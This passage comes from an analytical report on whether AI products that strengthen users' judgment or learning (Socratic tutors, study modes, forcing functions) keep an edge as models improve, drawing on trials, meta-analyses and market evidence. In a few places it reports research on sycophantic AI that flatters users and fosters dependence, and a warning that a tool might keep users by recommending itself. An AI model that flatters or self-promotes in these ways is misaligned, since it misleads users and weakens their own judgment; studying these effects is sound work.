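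The supervision mattered too. Tutors approved about three quarters of LearnLM's drafts with tiny changes or none. Of the drafts they did change, 44% needed a different pace, usually because the pupil had lost patience with the questions. One tutor described LearnLM asking a child to dig deeper into an answer when the child had already got it right and wanted to move on. Without someone to cut the questioning short, pupils might have learned less from the same model and instructions.

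The paper advises anyone repeating the experiment to use Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google has built LearnLM's abilities into Gemini. Every company that builds on Gemini now has access to whatever the training contributed. A product whose advantage comes from training can therefore lose that advantage when the underlying model gains the same abilities.

### Tools that instructors designed

The trial by Li and colleagues involved 7,200 students in 55 classes at 19 universities, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. Instructors built whatever AI tools they thought would suit their students, with few constraints on the design and technical help from the researchers. They made 33 types, including coaches that asked Socratic questions, practice for exams, and simulated clients whom students had to interview. The average class used AI for three teaching purposes.

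The researchers randomly chose which classes started at once and which waited a term, then compared how much each group's scores on supervised exams had changed from earlier years. The gain was 0.32 standard deviations when they analysed individual students and 0.26 when they analysed whole classes. The plausible ranges are wide, from 0.06 to 0.59 for students and from 0.02 to 0.51 for classes.

Li and colleagues attribute the gain to letting instructors design for their own classes. Most students ignored Maryland's centrally provided assistant, which is consistent with that explanation. But Li's trial had no group that received a ready-made chatbot, and it was too small to show which tools worked. Instructors who spend a term building something for their students may also rethink their explanations and exercises, which could raise scores without any AI. The gain came from the instructor,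 course and software together, and how much the model contributed is unknown.

The instructors also found that a design can depend on how well the model follows instructions. More than a third reported technical difficulties. One had rewritten the instructions several times, but the model "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions". A better model might have followed the instructions, so model progress could strengthen this kind of design.

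### How much belongs to the interface

| Trial | What differed between the groups | What could also explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| GRE tutors | The model | An hour of practice, which every AI tutor provided |
| Taipei | The order of problems | Longer study time |
| UK schools | A human tutor, or a trained model that a human checked | Instructions, context or supervision |
| 19 universities | Having the instructor's AI tools now or a term later | The instructor's extra work on the course |

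Design affects learning even when the model stays the same. The Taipei trial and the Turkish trial of GPT Tutor both show this, although the better-performing version in the Turkish trial also had the correct solutions. But the most convincing gains came from better practice, knowledge of the students, and teacher participation. Little of the evidence links gains to the look of the screen or to delaying the answer.

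The case is weaker for decisions. In the studies of doctors and meal choices, designs that made people think first changed which mistakes they made or how they reasoned, but did not make their final decisions significantly more accurate overall.

### When the AI improves

The accuracy condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. Suppose someone corrects half of an AI's errors and spoils only 4% of its right answers, an excellent record compared with the experiments so far. The ratio of these two rates is 12.5.

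| AI right alone | Ratio needed | Most a perfect person could add | This person and the AI together | Effect of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 20 points | 86.8% | +6.8 points |
| 90% | 9 | 10 points | 91.4% | +1.4 points |
| 95% | 19 | 5 points | 93.7% | −1.3 points |
| 99% | 99 | 1 point | 95.5% | −3.5 points |

The person checks the AI's answers as well in the last row as in the first. Their checking does harm in the last row because the AI makes few errors for them to correct and gives many right answers that they can wrongly change.

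Models can move down this table quickly. *StudentBench* notes that Google's Flash models went from 76% to 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, between May and September 2026. If the models' answers were suggestions for a person to check, the required ratio would have risen from about 3 to about 8.

The gain from a design can also depend on how accurate the model is. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where the AI was right 75% of the time, forcing led people to correct more of the AI's errors than simple explanations did, but also to make more mistakes when the AI was right. The net gain was about one point. If people responded in the same way to a better AI, the two effects would cancel out when it was right about 79% of the time, and at 90% forcing would leave people about 2.6 points worse off than simple explanations. By these rough estimates, a design that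 helps slightly with one model could do harm with a more accurate successor.

When the AI is very good, an interface can still raise accuracy, but mostly by persuading people to accept its suggestions. In the meal experiment, people given simple explanations turned about 28% of the AI's right suggestions into wrong answers. At that rate, with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would lose about 27 points of accuracy, while correcting all of its errors would gain only 5. The best design for accuracy would then teach people when to defer, which is a poor fit for a company that sells independent judgment.

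People's behaviour would change with a better AI. They might learn to trust it and overrule it less. The remaining errors might also be harder to catch. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgments can be correlated because both draw on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. A person who learned from the same textbooks as the model will tend to miss mistakes that come from those textbooks.

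People may also respond to a better AI by giving it harder work, which would be more favourable to augmenting products. If a lawyer stops asking for routine clauses and starts asking about unsettled law, the AI may again be right only 70% of the time, and the lawyer's corrections will matter as much as before. The gain would then survive on the hardest work people attempt, though not on any particular task.

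### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

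| Comparison | Average effect (Hedges' *g*) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The split in the last two rows is what one would expect from the accuracy condition. One experiment in the collection shows the same split with the interface held constant. The AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues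 suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

If that is right, a design that works today may stop working when the model becomes better than its users at the task, even if nothing else about the product changes. Experiments that compare different tasks cannot prove this, because tasks involving hotel reviews and birds differ in more than how good people are at them. No one replaced the AI with a better one while keeping the same people and the same task.

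The experiments also found no significant effect from showing an explanation or the AI's confidence, two of the features designers have worked on most. The type of task mattered more. On tasks where people chose among set options, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, they did somewhat better (+0.19). This gain was not significant by itself, because only 34 results came from such tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

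A re-analysis of these experiments, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), compared the combined performance of people and AI with the better of the two working alone. Explanations were associated with gains when people also learned how their decisions had turned out, and with losses when they did not. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that people benefit from explanations once they have learned when the AI is reliable, which would make their training part of the design.

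The gain from feedback may not carry over from one model to another. Someone who has learned that an AI is bad with dates and good with names has learned about one model, and a new version could make that knowledge out of date. For the gain to last, feedback would have to continue after each change of model. A product could provide that feedback, at least on tasks where the right answer eventually becomes known.

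Most of the pooled experiments came before chatbots were common, and *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that uses software to add new studies as they appear, again finds that people with AI do significantly better than people alone and significantly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Its abstract reports one overall average, not a separate one for language models. In Everett's study, which did use a language model, neither group of doctors outscored GPT-4 working alone.

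There is little evidence that a design's accuracy gains last as models improve. Gains may last in creative work and in tasks where people still know more than the AI.

### Aims that accuracy leaves out

Defenders of products that augment users' judgment can reply that accuracy is only one aim, alongside users' skill and control over their own decisions. Control includes accountability, meaning that someone can answer for a decision, and making choices that depend on one's own values.

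The case that the effect comes from the interface is strongest for skill. An exam taken without AI measures what the student has learned, not the accuracy of the AI they practised with. Better models do not seem to remove the harm from giving answers on demand, since it appeared in the persistence experiments even with GPT-5. A more capable model would supply answers to more of a person's work, so if anything the temptation to ask for them would grow.

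The value of the skill may shrink as AI improves. If an AI does a task correctly 99% of the time and is always available, people have less reason to learn it. A common reason given for learning the skill anyway is to check the AI, but that benefit shrinks too. Suppose training raises the share of AI errors that an expert corrects from 20% to 50%. This adds 6 points of accuracy with an AI that is right 80% of the time, but only 0.3 points with one that is right 99% of the time. The remaining reasons to keep a skill are that the AI may fail or become unavailable, that society wants some people who understand the work, and that many people like being good at things. The evidence supports the claim that design can protect learning whatever the model, at least among students over hours or months. It doesn't show how much people will give up for that protection.

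Vaccaro and colleagues point out that comparing people using AI with people working alone makes sense where legal, ethical or safety reasons prevent full automation. If a judge must decide the case, for example, letting the AI decide alone is not an option. The average gain in this comparison was 0.64, and it was larger (0.74) where the AI was better than the person, so better models improve people's decisions.

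But that gain comes from having advice at all, which a plain interface also provides. A rule that a person must sign off may only keep them "ceremonially" in the loop, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* puts it. An augmenting design would have to make the person more accountable, for instance by recording the doctor's own diagnosis before the AI's appears, as in Everett's study. That record would be useful however accurate the model became, but none of the experiments tested whether it helps anyone find the cause of a mistake or hold the right person responsible. Legislators could also drop the requirement for a human once the AI was clearly better. The need for accountability is well founded, but the advantage of a particular design is a guess.

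The argument from values concerns choices where no answer is right for everyone, such as a patient's choice between a treatment that offers two more years of life with constant nausea and one that offers one good year. The AI's recommendation can't be called accurate until the patient has worked out what matters to them, so the demand for a ratio of 19 or 99 doesn't apply.

Even with better models, people have a reason to think through their own choices. An AI might learn to predict what patients would choose after careful thought, and if it was right 95% of the time, the ratio of 19 would seem to return. But the patient's careful thought is the standard for judging the prediction. If patients accept the prediction without thinking, that standard is missing, and nobody would find out if their priorities had changed.

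Experiments offer little help in judging this, because researchers usually choose tasks with a right answer so that they can score them. Zheng's study of everyday plans comes closest. People who had told the AI their preferences accepted more of its plans, including flawed ones, so collecting people's preferences evidently does not ensure that they think about their choice.

Most decisions mix facts with values, which suggests dividing the work. In medicine, the AI could estimate how likely each treatment is to succeed, and the patient could decide which risks are worth taking. As models improved, the estimates would get better and the patient would still have as much to decide. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. In these, the two together did better than the better of the two alone, with an average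 effect size of 0.22, but with so few results that could easily be chance.

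## Whether augmenting products can keep the advantage

A design that helps people learn or decide better, and continues to do so as models improve, gives a company a lasting advantage only if rivals cannot easily adopt it and enough customers choose it over something easier. Trials showing that the design works don't establish either condition, because an effective design can still be simple to copy or unpleasant to use.

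### What advocates of augmentation claim

*AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) describes a history professor who asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. The chatbot gave the consensus view, that Jefferson championed democracy and also owned slaves. Historians learn to ask who wrote an account and what other accounts exist, but most readers have no such training. Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, wants AI to act as a "provocateur" that criticises the user's work instead of completing it. It would point out thin arguments and hidden assumptions, and ask whether the task is worth doing. A spreadsheet could prompt people to state the assumptions behind a formula.

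Sarkar concedes that constant criticism would frustrate users, and suggests interfaces that work less like a chat and more like maps or algebraic notation. The essay is about what software makers should build, and doesn't claim that such tools will outsell assistants. Sarkar also notes that software for critical thinking can be "remarkably simple", which is good for users but makes a company's design easier for rivals to copy.

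*It makes you think* (2025), a later paper on the same idea, argues that it matters whether users do some of the critical thinking themselves, even if the software or the AI can do it and the finished report is good. It reasons that the most important product of knowledge work is the change in the worker's own thinking. A manager who pays for the report may disagree, which matters to anyone selling such tools.

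In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) makes an economic case for augmentation over automation. Augmentation lets people do things they never could before, while automation replicates what they already do. Putting robot cashiers in existing bookshops might have cut costs a little, but Jeff Bezos's Amazon changed how people find and buy books. Brynjolfsson concludes that "automating labor ultimately unlocks less value than augmenting it to create something new". Workers whom machines can replace also lose bargaining power, and the trap is that this leaves them too weak to change the arrangement.

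His argument covers far more than designs that make people think. One of his examples of augmentation is a bulldozer, which makes a worker more productive without requiring any reflection. He also expects an unregulated market to favour automation too much, because managers can easily test a machine that takes over one existing task and US tax law taxes capital more lightly than labour. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

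A company that pays to train its workers may also lose them to a competitor. An employer that chooses a slower AI tool because it builds skill takes the same risk, since the employer pays for the lost time and the worker can take the skill elsewhere. Brynjolfsson therefore gives governments a reason to support augmentation, but gives investors little reason to expect its sellers to profit. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, dispute the premise that building AI to match human performance must harm jobs and equality, which would weaken the case for government support too.

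### How quickly designs spread

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released learning modes within about four months of each other in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT* noted that study mode closely resembled Claude's earlier version. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes OpenAI's and Google's modes in much the same terms and adds that nobody had yet tested them systematically in live classrooms.

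The companies may not have copied one another. Socratic teaching is ancient, and Furze (2025) writes in *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode* that Google and Magic School, which makes AI tools for schools, had already used the approach. Whether rivals copied the idea or came up with it themselves makes little difference to a company trying to stay ahead.

The instructions behind such a mode are easy to copy, and study mode's seem to fit on about a page. But the same instructions can produce different behaviour on different models. Furze, an education consultant, gave study mode a difficult maths problem. It prompted him to recall related topics he had studied when it ran on o3, a reasoning model in the paid plan. On GPT-4o, the default in the free version, it worked through the answer much as ordinary ChatGPT did. A company with a better model may therefore also have the better version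 of a copied design, so the advantage would still depend on the model.

If OpenAI carries out its plan to train study mode's behaviour into its main models, companies that build tutors on those models will get better Socratic behaviour with little work, but so will their competitors. Furze thinks that OpenAI is "reclaiming territory" from dozens of small companies that built Socratic chatbots on its models, and that Magic School "should probably be worried". He is making a prediction and gives no figures on whether such companies have lost customers.

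Products that do the work for the user can adopt these designs too. The forcing questions that Ghosh and colleagues tested apply to an AI's plan, and an AI that carries out long tasks usually has one. Before starting work, the system could ask users to find the assumption in a step, and let them turn the question off for routine jobs. Anthropic's Claude Code can write all of the code, but it already has an optional Learning style that leaves some for the user to write. Buyers who sometimes want help thinking may not need a separate product.

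Copying will probably get easier as AI takes over more software development. Forethought, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has considered this for tools that improve people's reasoning. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that better interfaces, among other things, can make useful applications arrive sooner, but perhaps only by weeks or months for those with obvious commercial value. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that automation might later make the early work "trivially easy to replicate". Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* suggests working on benchmarks instead, because developers may keep trying to beat a good test for a long time.

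These writers want society to have the tools at a critical moment, so a lead of a few months may be enough for them. A company usually needs a longer lead to recover its costs. Forethought expects the lead to last longer where the market offers little reward, which means rivals are least likely to copy the designs that few customers will pay for.

### What is harder to copy

Some parts of a product take more than a page of instructions to reproduce.

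| What the product has | What it allows | How a rival could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Records of a user's past errors | Questions aimed at mistakes the user tends to make | Collect its own over months, or persuade the user to transfer them |
| A place in a course or clinical workflow | Help that fits this week's problem or this patient | Win over the instructor or the hospital |
| Authority to switch direct answers off | Practice that the user can't skip | Offer the same control to schools |
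| Checked teaching material | Fewer wrong hints | Write or license it |

Records of errors could improve the designs that already work best. A contrastive explanation, for example, depends on a good guess about what the person would have chosen. Suppose a radiologist sees 20 X-rays of a certain type each month and misreads two of them. A new product would need ten months to record 20 errors. An established product could already ask for the radiologist's own reading first on X-rays of that type and show its suggestion immediately on the rest.

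General assistants are collecting records as well. ChatGPT's study mode uses memory from earlier chats, and Furze noticed it saving new memories far more often than ordinary ChatGPT did. OpenAI has since described software that tracks a learner's engagement and persistence over time. But recording users' errors requires knowing which of their answers were wrong, and a chatbot often lacks that information. A course has marked exams, and a hospital may eventually have a confirmed diagnosis.

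*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) shows why having a place in the course matters especially for Socratic products. Each student used one of four versions of a programming assistant, which differed in whether they gave direct help or asked questions and in whether they had information about the problem.

| Average queries per problem | Assistant had the problem's context | Assistant lacked it |
|---|---|---|
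| Socratic | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| Direct | 4.1 | 4.7 |

Without the context, students needed about twice as many exchanges with the Socratic assistant. The direct assistant was nearly as quick without it, presumably because a student's question often contains enough information to answer it. The Socratic assistant also has to know what the student is working toward in order to ask a useful question.

The instructors in the trial by Li and colleagues supplied such context themselves. They built tutors for a specific week of a course and homework coaches given the terminology of the software students were using, and 19 of the 55 classes had a Socratic coach. The advantage then belongs mostly to the instructor, who could take the same material to another company. In a hospital, a tool that asks for the doctor's diagnosis before giving advice has to appear where doctors write their notes, so the supplier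 of the medical records system may be better placed than a specialist company.

Authority over direct answers is easier for rivals to match. Schools on some of OpenAI's education plans can already require study mode.

In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Sal Khan relies on the last row of the table. He founded Khan Academy, which offers free online lessons and practice problems and an AI tutor called Khanmigo. He contrasts Khanmigo with products that are "little more than wrappers around major large language models", because it has safety guardrails and draws on lessons and exercises that people wrote. Checked material seems to matter, since GPT Tutor had correct solutions and GPT Base did not. But stronger models make fewer mistakes without such material, so the material may become less valuable.

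Meyer, in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, replies that Khanmigo had advantages most competitors lack, including early access to OpenAI's technology, support from Microsoft and endorsements from public officials, but students still made little use of it. If Khanmigo failed, he asks, "what hope then should the rest of the edtech industry place in chatbot tutors?"

Trust may be the hardest advantage to copy. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, another Forethought article, predicts that good reasoning tools will become easy to build and that the hard part will be getting people to trust the right ones. It also warns that an early but mediocre tool could keep its users after better ones appear, partly by recommending itself. That advantage wouldn't depend on the underlying model, but it would go to the company that arrived first, whether or not its product improved anyone's judgment.

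### Whether people choose to be challenged

In experiments, most people prefer an AI that agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports one in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI (eager to agree and flatter), a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%. The published test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%, but not which got which, so at least a fifth of people chose the challenging AI.

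The reasons people gave for their choice are more useful to a designer than the totals. People who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say it understood them best. They were more likely than those who chose the challenging AI to say theirs was easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often cited objective advice. A company could probably sell a challenging AI to people who want a second opinion, and it might win over some others by making that AI seem more understanding.

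Other experiments found the same preference in ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than other responses. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday tasks with an AI that was objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They rated the objective AI 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction on average, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the ordinary one. But they exchanged about as many messages with the objective AI as with the others (3.57 on average, compared with 3.28 to 3.41). Ratings may therefore exaggerate how quickly people would leave, although a single session is weak evidence of whether they would come back.

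Disagreeing with someone is different from withholding an answer, and a student who wants to pass an exam might accept either. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) is closer to the products in question. It compared two AI tutors over several programming sessions. One led students through reflective dialogue and the other helped them improve their prompts. Students with the reflective tutor did worse on the tasks at first, but by the final session they had caught up and were learning more. They still rated their tutor less favourably. Buçinca and colleagues found that people also rated forcing functions less favourably, but by a smaller margin.

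OpenAI hopes that, despite such dislike, students who try study mode will "see that actually you learn faster" and so keep using it, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT ‘study mode’ feature aims to encourage critical thinking*. For that to happen, students would have to notice how much they are learning, which those in the Turkish trial failed to do with either chatbot.

Even people who like AI that challenges them don't always want it to. The designer Maggie Appleton instructed Claude to question its users, then asked it what "the men of the Enlightenment" believed. Claude told her that the Enlightenment was not a unified school of thought and suggested narrower questions. She liked the answer, but concedes that most users will usually want a quick summary.

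People might choose differently if they chose in advance. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) proposes tools that help people make decisions they would endorse, including recommendation systems that aim at users' considered values instead of short-term engagement. For example, a student with no homework due on Sunday evening could lock study mode on for the coming week. Parents can already set study-mode hours for teenagers. None of the experiments on preferences offered people this kind of advance choice.

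### How much people use these products

OpenAI's two accounts of study mode don't include figures on how many people use it or how often they switch it off. In the company's trial, some students used the mode much more than others, even in a timed session. Furze expects frustrated or bored students to switch to ordinary ChatGPT or another service, and doubts whether students "will actually bother using" study mode.

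In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, seven of the 30 students (23%) whose Socratic assistant had full context said they had also used an outside chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. Furze would predict this pattern, but the difference was not significant and did not appear in the Socratic group without context. The students' most common complaint was that the assistant gave too little support or was too general or inflexible.

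Khanmigo has a longer record. In WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, Khan says it was "a non-event" for many students because they didn't use it much. He compares it to a teacher who sits at the back of the class and waits for students to ask for help. The education news outlet Chalkbeat describes an independent study in which University of Toronto economist Philip Oreopoulos randomly assigned low-performing students from 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy during the school day. The students rarely used Khanmigo when they had the option.

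*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, from NSSA, a tutoring research programme at Stanford, reports that students in two districts serving high-poverty populations used the AI so little that researchers couldn't tell whether it worked.

Low use doesn't show that students were avoiding the questions in particular. Only about 15% of students with access used Maryland's assistant, which had no Socratic rules. Most optional educational software has low use, which researchers call the five-percent problem because only about 5% of students use a typical product as directed. Barshay writes that the rest either don't log in at home or sit idly through the scheduled time in class.

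Low use can hide a good design. Suppose a tutor raises the scores of students who use it as directed by 0.2 standard deviations and does nothing for anyone else. If 5% of students do so, the average gain across the school is 0.01, too small for the school to notice. If half do, it is 0.1. Companies can also make their products look more effective by counting only heavy users, who may be keener students anyway. Meyer says that when Khan Academy lowered the amount of use required for inclusion in a recent study, the measured effect shrank to almost nothing.

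Goblins, the maths website from the Arizona study, only partly had the problem. Half of its 6,000 students did two problems a week, but only 6% used it for half an hour.

Jing Liu, who led the study, thinks students liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, which could also speak Spanish and six other languages. The site also reached some students who are often hard to engage, including English learners and students with disabilities. Rivals could easily copy the cartoon. Barshay suggests that teachers' control over the problems, including the option to upload their own, may also have helped. Another maths site, ASSISTments, had strong results with small amounts of teacher-assigned practice.

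### When institutions choose for users

Even if users leave demanding products when they can, schools and hospitals may still buy those products for them. A school has good reason to want a tutor that withholds answers, because its students will take exams without AI. Furze expects that schools may one day be able to force students to use study mode through Canvas, the software many schools use to run courses. The governments of New South Wales and South Australia have been trying their own chatbots for students as an alternative to commercial ones.

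Schools control only their own accounts, and a student with a phone can reach an open chatbot in seconds. Assignments and exams give schools more influence over how students use AI. A supervised exam without AI, for example, gives students a reason to practise with the tutor the school has bought.

Buyers may also care about more than the design. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* says that OpenAI has promoted ChatGPT Edu to universities since 2024 to lock in users. A university that has already paid for a general assistant with a learning mode needs a strong reason to buy another tutor. Some buyers do look for evidence, as Maryland did before deciding whether to offer its assistant to all 40,000 students. Large companies also know about the problem of low use. Google's *Learners and educators are AI’s new “super users”* defines a "5% problem" as the risk that AI's benefits reach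 only the most privileged or motivated students.

Hospitals have a weaker reason to choose designs that make people think, because answering first did not make the doctors in Everett's study more accurate and may have made them less so. A hospital that wanted accurate decisions this year would probably choose the AI-first version, though one that trains young doctors might prefer to have them answer first, in the hope that this builds skill. The record of the doctor's own diagnosis could help a hospital investigate mistakes, but it could also help a patient sue.

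Regulators can change what institutions want. The EU's AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, lending and education as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. High-risk systems include those that evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results are used to steer a student's learning, so a tutor that assesses students to choose their next lesson could be covered.

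The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 probably won't give augmenting products much of an advantage. It requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but not that they accept fewer wrong suggestions, so a provider might comply with a notice and some training material. Under a stricter reading, every provider would have to add something like a forcing function, so having one wouldn't set any seller apart. Companies that could prove their design reduced overreliance might still gain if regulators or buyers began asking for proof.

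### Evidence that would show an edge

An augmenting product with an advantage would have higher retention, a higher price or a larger market share than a rival built on the same model, though each of these could also have another cause.

| Observation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Customers renew more often | Long contracts, or records that are hard to move |
| Customers pay more | Better teaching material, support or reputation |
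| Market share grows | Lower prices, or a bundle with other software |

A company could separate the design's effect from these causes by selling two versions of its product, one that withholds answers and one that gives them, with the same model, price, material and support. It would randomly assign new schools to one version or the other and compare renewals after a year. If 60% of schools normally renewed, the company would need about 350 schools in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. It could then move both versions to a stronger model and see whether the difference in renewals remained.

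That experiment would show that customers value the design, but not that rivals are unable to copy it. The launch of study mode in July 2025 offers a natural test of whether they can, because it gave anyone with a ChatGPT account a free Socratic tutor. If companies selling Socratic tutors kept their customers and prices afterward, they probably had something that OpenAI could not easily match. If they lost customers faster than companies selling other educational software, Furze was right.

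Retention is an ambiguous measure for products that strengthen judgment. People may stay with an AI because it flatters them, and students may leave an AI tutor because it has taught them what they needed. Renewals by schools and employers avoid part of this problem because new learners arrive each year. Even so, a company would need to test users without the AI to show that customers who stayed were also learning more.
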